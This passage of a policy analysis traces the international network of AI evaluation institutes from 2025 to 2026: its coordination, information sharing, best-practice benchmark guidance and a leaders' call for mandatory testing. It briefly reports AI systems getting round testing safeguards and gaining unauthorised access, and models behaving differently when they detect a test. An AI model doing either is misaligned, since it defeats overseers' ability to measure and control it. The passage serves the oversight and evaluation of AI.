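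The same authors gave the main objection, which is that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew that the results would be shared more widely. The comparison with money laundering is weak on this point because banks are legally required to report suspicious transactions however widely the reports are shared, while an AI company that volunteers a model for testing can withhold it.

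The objection is strongest for results from before a model's release, when a leak could help competitors most. It is weaker for results that members exchange after release, or for a short warning that leaves out technical details. A channel limited to such material would probably do little damage to goodwill and would still help members that have no access of their own. For national security tests, Adan and colleagues suggested a smaller circle of countries that already share intelligence.

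### What evaluators should publish

In July 2026, the Canadian institute addressed a related question in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* It argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. They should explain what a test was for, how they ran it, which version of the model they used and how uncertain the result is. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, for instance, they should add that its score on similar questions would probably fall between 74% and 89%. Few headline scores from the 2025 joint tests came with such a range.

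The institute would make exceptions for material that could help someone cause harm, such as questions about building weapons or successful ways to bypass a model's safeguards. It would also hold back part of each test set, because developers may train later models on published questions, which would make those models look better than they are. The test sets from the multilingual exercise, by contrast, went into Moonshot's public repository.

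This advice covers what evaluators of all kinds should publish and does not set rules for what governments exchange in private. It names the Network's members among the trusted bodies that could securely receive details of jailbreaks, but does not specify how they would receive them or whether all ten members would qualify. The Network's own best-practice document of the same month is also guidance for people who run tests.

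### Reporting serious incidents

The Network does not appear to have a procedure for reporting serious AI incidents. The Seoul statement listed monitoring safety incidents as a possible area of cooperation, but the mission statement does not include it among its four areas of work. To set up a procedure, members would need to agree on what counts as an incident, whom to tell, how quickly, and what the recipients could pass on.

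Thurnherr thought that common definitions of an incident would make an international reporting system easier to set up, but that detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies could reveal weaknesses that would help someone steal a model. Until members agree on a procedure, a government that learns of a serious incident has to decide for itself which other members to warn.

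## British coordination and the Network's work from December 2025 to December 2026

The Network's members met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The US institute hosted the meeting, and researchers and companies joined the technical workshops. On 9 December the UK government announced that members at the meeting had confirmed a new name for the Network and the UK as its new Network Coordinator. The new name refers to measurement and evaluation but does not mention safety.

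### What the coordinator does

The British government described the role only vaguely, as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI. In February 2026, the UK institute wrote in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that, as coordinator, it would lead the work of turning members' discussions into detailed guidance. It announced the first guidance document in July. Much of a secretariat's work is carrying a text from one meeting to the next, so the UK institute has in effect taken on part of the job that the 2024 proposals gave to a permanent staff. Neither the government nor the Network appears to have published a budget or a list of duties for this work.

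The Network's public documents do not distinguish between a chair, who normally presides over meetings, and a coordinator, who keeps joint work moving. Neither post seems to have come with the power to overrule a member. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still presented the coordinator's role as leadership and promised that the UK would "lead from the front".

No public document makes clear what happened to the American chair. The UK government did not mention it in December, and NIST mentioned neither a chair nor a coordinator when it described the Network in February. The British announcement presents the coordinator's role and the new name as part of the same set of changes, which suggests that members created a new post. Yoo's report of July 2025, however, pointed to a planned handover of the old one. Members may have abolished the chair or let it lapse.

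The length of the British role is also unclear. The UK institute referred to its role "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term but does not rule out an extension.

### The British and American accounts of February 2026

In February the members published a list of points on which they agreed, and the British and American governments gave different reasons for it. The UK institute wrote that people needed shared ways to understand AI systems before they could trust and confidently adopt them. NIST gave the more national reasons described earlier, about American values and authoritarian influence, and added that the US institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

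The two accounts also differ on how much the members had agreed. The UK institute wrote of growing agreement on the core principles of evaluation. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and limited it to automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. NIST also said the consensus reflected many of the US institute's own efforts, including draft guidance then open for public comment.

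The difference is probably partly due to audience, since NIST had to justify an international network to an administration that had dropped the language of AI safety. Nothing on the list requires members to accept each other's reasons for taking part, which may be why both governments could publish it in the same month.

### Two readings of the new name

The new name could be a sign that the Network is retreating from work on risk. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) counts the Network among several bodies that have dropped the word, and cites a draft document that described a "re-focus" of its priorities. The British announcement mentions trust, jobs and innovation, but not risk. In February, members left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. Their 2024 mission statement had included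 research on risks in the first area of joint work.

Members may instead have settled on a narrower task they could all accept. The EU AI Office enforces a law, and the US institute has orders to support American innovation. Their staff can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on what a government should do about the result. Evaluation had been the institutes' main activity from the start, and good measurement also helps in judging dangers.

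The joint work changed along with the name, which gives the first reading some support. In 2025 members tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages and whether attackers could hijack AI agents. In 2026 their main joint product was guidance on measuring what models can do, which did not cover safeguards. But this is weak evidence of what each government thinks about the risks, because members can study safety at home while agreeing to narrower joint work.

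### From the February list to the Seoul meeting

The list has eight areas of consensus:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose settings that suit the aim, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts.
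- They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
- They should write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them.
- They should estimate uncertainty and make test conditions resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these. Several match lessons from the earlier joint tests, which showed that different settings produced different scores for the same model and that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. A list of five open questions covers the harder matters. Three institutes then wrote papers on one question each, and the UK institute summarised the papers in July.

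| Open question in February | Work published by July |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations rest on a "risk model", a theory of how harm could come about? | No separate paper on the UK institute's list |
| What should evaluators prioritise when money, time and staff are short? | French paper: start from the decision that the test will inform, run light tests first, and go deeper only if they find something |
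| What information should evaluators share? | Canadian paper: be open by default, with exceptions for dangerous material |
| How flexible should templates for reports be? | No separate paper on the UK institute's list |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them? | Singaporean paper: build realistic test environments, look at how a system reached its result, and combine automatic and human grading |

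Each paper came from one institute, so it did not need the agreement of the nine other members. However, an outside evaluator cannot tell whether the rest of the Network accepts the advice.

Members also planned to meet at the AI Impact Summit in India, where they hoped to compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. The UK institute did not mention the meeting in its July account, so it is unclear what, if anything, members decided there.

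The Network next met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Companies and civil society groups also attended. Members showed one another their testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. The Network completed its first guidance document at the same time.

### What the guidance tells evaluators to do

The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI models they did not build for businesses or governments. It covers the use of existing benchmarks to test large language models automatically, for example to measure how well a model answers graduate-level science questions.

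The evaluator first writes down why anyone needs the result and exactly which ability the test should measure. It then surveys public benchmarks and rejects any on which the leading models all score about the same, since these no longer show which model is better. It also checks whether the questions might have been in the model's training data.

Next, the evaluator divides the questions into three separate groups. Perhaps two to five questions are for informal experiments. About 70–80% are for tuning, which means trying different prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% are for the final score. The evaluator must not look at the final group while tuning. Otherwise it may pick a prompt that happens to suit those questions and report a score the model could not repeat on new ones. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

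Splitting the benchmark makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the model gets about 80% of those 46 right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, compared with less than 6 if all 200 questions counted. The members describe the percentages for the split as a rule of thumb and note that a very large benchmark would not need such a big share for tuning.

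Evaluators comparing models should always score the answers by the same criteria. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. The American and British teams had run into this problem in the 2024 pilot.

The evaluator should do a small trial run before the full one and keep complete logs, including the model's version and settings. If another AI model grades the answers, people should also grade a sample to check it. Someone should read transcripts for signs that the model looked up the answers online, behaved differently because it detected the test, or was a degraded version supplied by the company hosting it.

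Much of this advice rests on American work. The document refers readers about ten times to NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's guidance on automated benchmark tests, and takes its three principles of test design from that guidance: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. In July it still linked to the draft that NIST had released for comment. British and Singaporean testing software and guides also appear throughout. The US therefore had a good deal of influence on the Network's first guidance after the UK became coordinator, because it supplied a text that others could build on.

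That influence could be hard to sustain. The US institute's acting head was also running NIST in November, when Euronews published *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

Members published the guidance through their own websites. The UK institute announced it, and the Singaporean institute's site has a copy. Australia described the contents in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) and referred readers to the British page. Australia contributed through its AI Safety Institute, which did not yet exist when the Network first met.

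### Why the guidance is so narrow

The Network left out how to build new tests and how to interpret results. It also left out several whole kinds of evaluation:

- tests of safeguards
- tests of agents
- tests of propensities, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- assessments of specialist skills that need an expert to judge them
- "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do something
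- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging field that the document mentions only briefly.

The document also gives little attention to some points from February. It has no sections on languages and cultures or on how to write a report, although three of the eight areas of consensus were largely about reporting.

The members explained that new third-party evaluators would probably start with automated tests and use them on a large scale. That is a good reason to leave out uplift studies, which need human participants, and perhaps the construction of new benchmarks. But beginners need more help than experts in deciding what a score means, so it is a poor reason to leave out interpretation. Members would probably also have found interpretation the hardest subject to agree on, since it quickly raises the question of which results should worry a government.

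The Network had also chosen its subject before writing the document. According to NIST, the San Diego meeting had concentrated on automated evaluations, and the American draft covered the same subject. Members could write about it fairly quickly because much of the detail was available elsewhere. A shortage of staff may also have influenced the choice, but the Network has not said how many people worked on the text.

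Every member except the US had taken part in joint tests of AI agents in 2025, so lack of experience cannot explain the absence of agents from the document. It refers evaluators to other organisations' guides on agents, and the UK institute wrote that members would give agents particular attention in their next best practices. The official explanation is therefore probably true but incomplete. This subject was also easier to choose because members largely agreed on it and someone had already drafted a text.

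### The September 2026 call for mandatory testing

Two months later, a group of national leaders asked for much more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the appeal, and the Finnish president's office published it. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Evaluators would look for such behaviour mainly by testing agents, safeguards and propensities, three areas the Network's guidance had set aside.

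The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region had access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

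The Network overlaps with only part of what the call proposes. Its members work on common methods and have always planned to involve countries at different levels of development. But they cannot make a company hand over a model, and they have no procedure for verifying compliance. The call does not mention the Network, although the leaders wanted a new institution to build on existing mechanisms.

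At the launch, Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission, and noted that the US, the UK, France and Japan had not signed (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The call remained open, so others may have joined since. The table shows which Network members were on the list of 21 September and which signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris on 9 November.

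| Network member | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | Did not sign |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Signed, through the Commission's president | Did not sign |
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Japan | Did not sign | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Not on the list | Did not sign |
| Singapore | Signed | Did not sign |
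| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Half of the Network's members supported the call in September, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which have led the Network, did not. Their lack of support would seriously hinder a new body, because many of the most advanced models come from American companies and the UK institute has long had the most money for testing them.

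But a missing signature does not prove opposition. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. Burnham may have preferred a process that the UK would run. France, Japan and the UK also accepted some of the same aims in Paris seven weeks later.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, places lighter demands on companies. Developers promised to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is well short of mandatory testing before release. Nine companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories also committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems. They saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements,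 but left open whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help.

The declaration's signatories recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare, and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, although the Network's members had not settled how flexible such a format should be. The declaration gives the Network no money or staff for any of this, and six of the Network's ten members did not sign it.

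### The next coordinator, new members and a permanent office

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public announcement of a coordinator for 2027, a new member or a permanent office. The UK could continue as coordinator, and some observers wanted it to take on more. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argued that the UK should help other middle powers to cooperate. That argument might strengthen the case for the UK to coordinate the Network for another year, or it might draw British officials towards a different group of countries.

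Germany is the most obvious candidate for a new seat. It takes part in the Network only through the EU, but on 8 June 2026 it formally decided to found its own AI Safety and Security Institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the institute's scope as unsettled. There is no public sign that Germany has asked to join, and the Network has never published rules for admitting anyone.

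Countries outside the Network can also approach the UK directly. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreeing to explore closer cooperation between the UK institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. This would include sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement is not legally binding and does not mention the Network. If the cooperation goes ahead, Norway could get some of the benefits of membership without waiting for ten members to decide whether to admit it.
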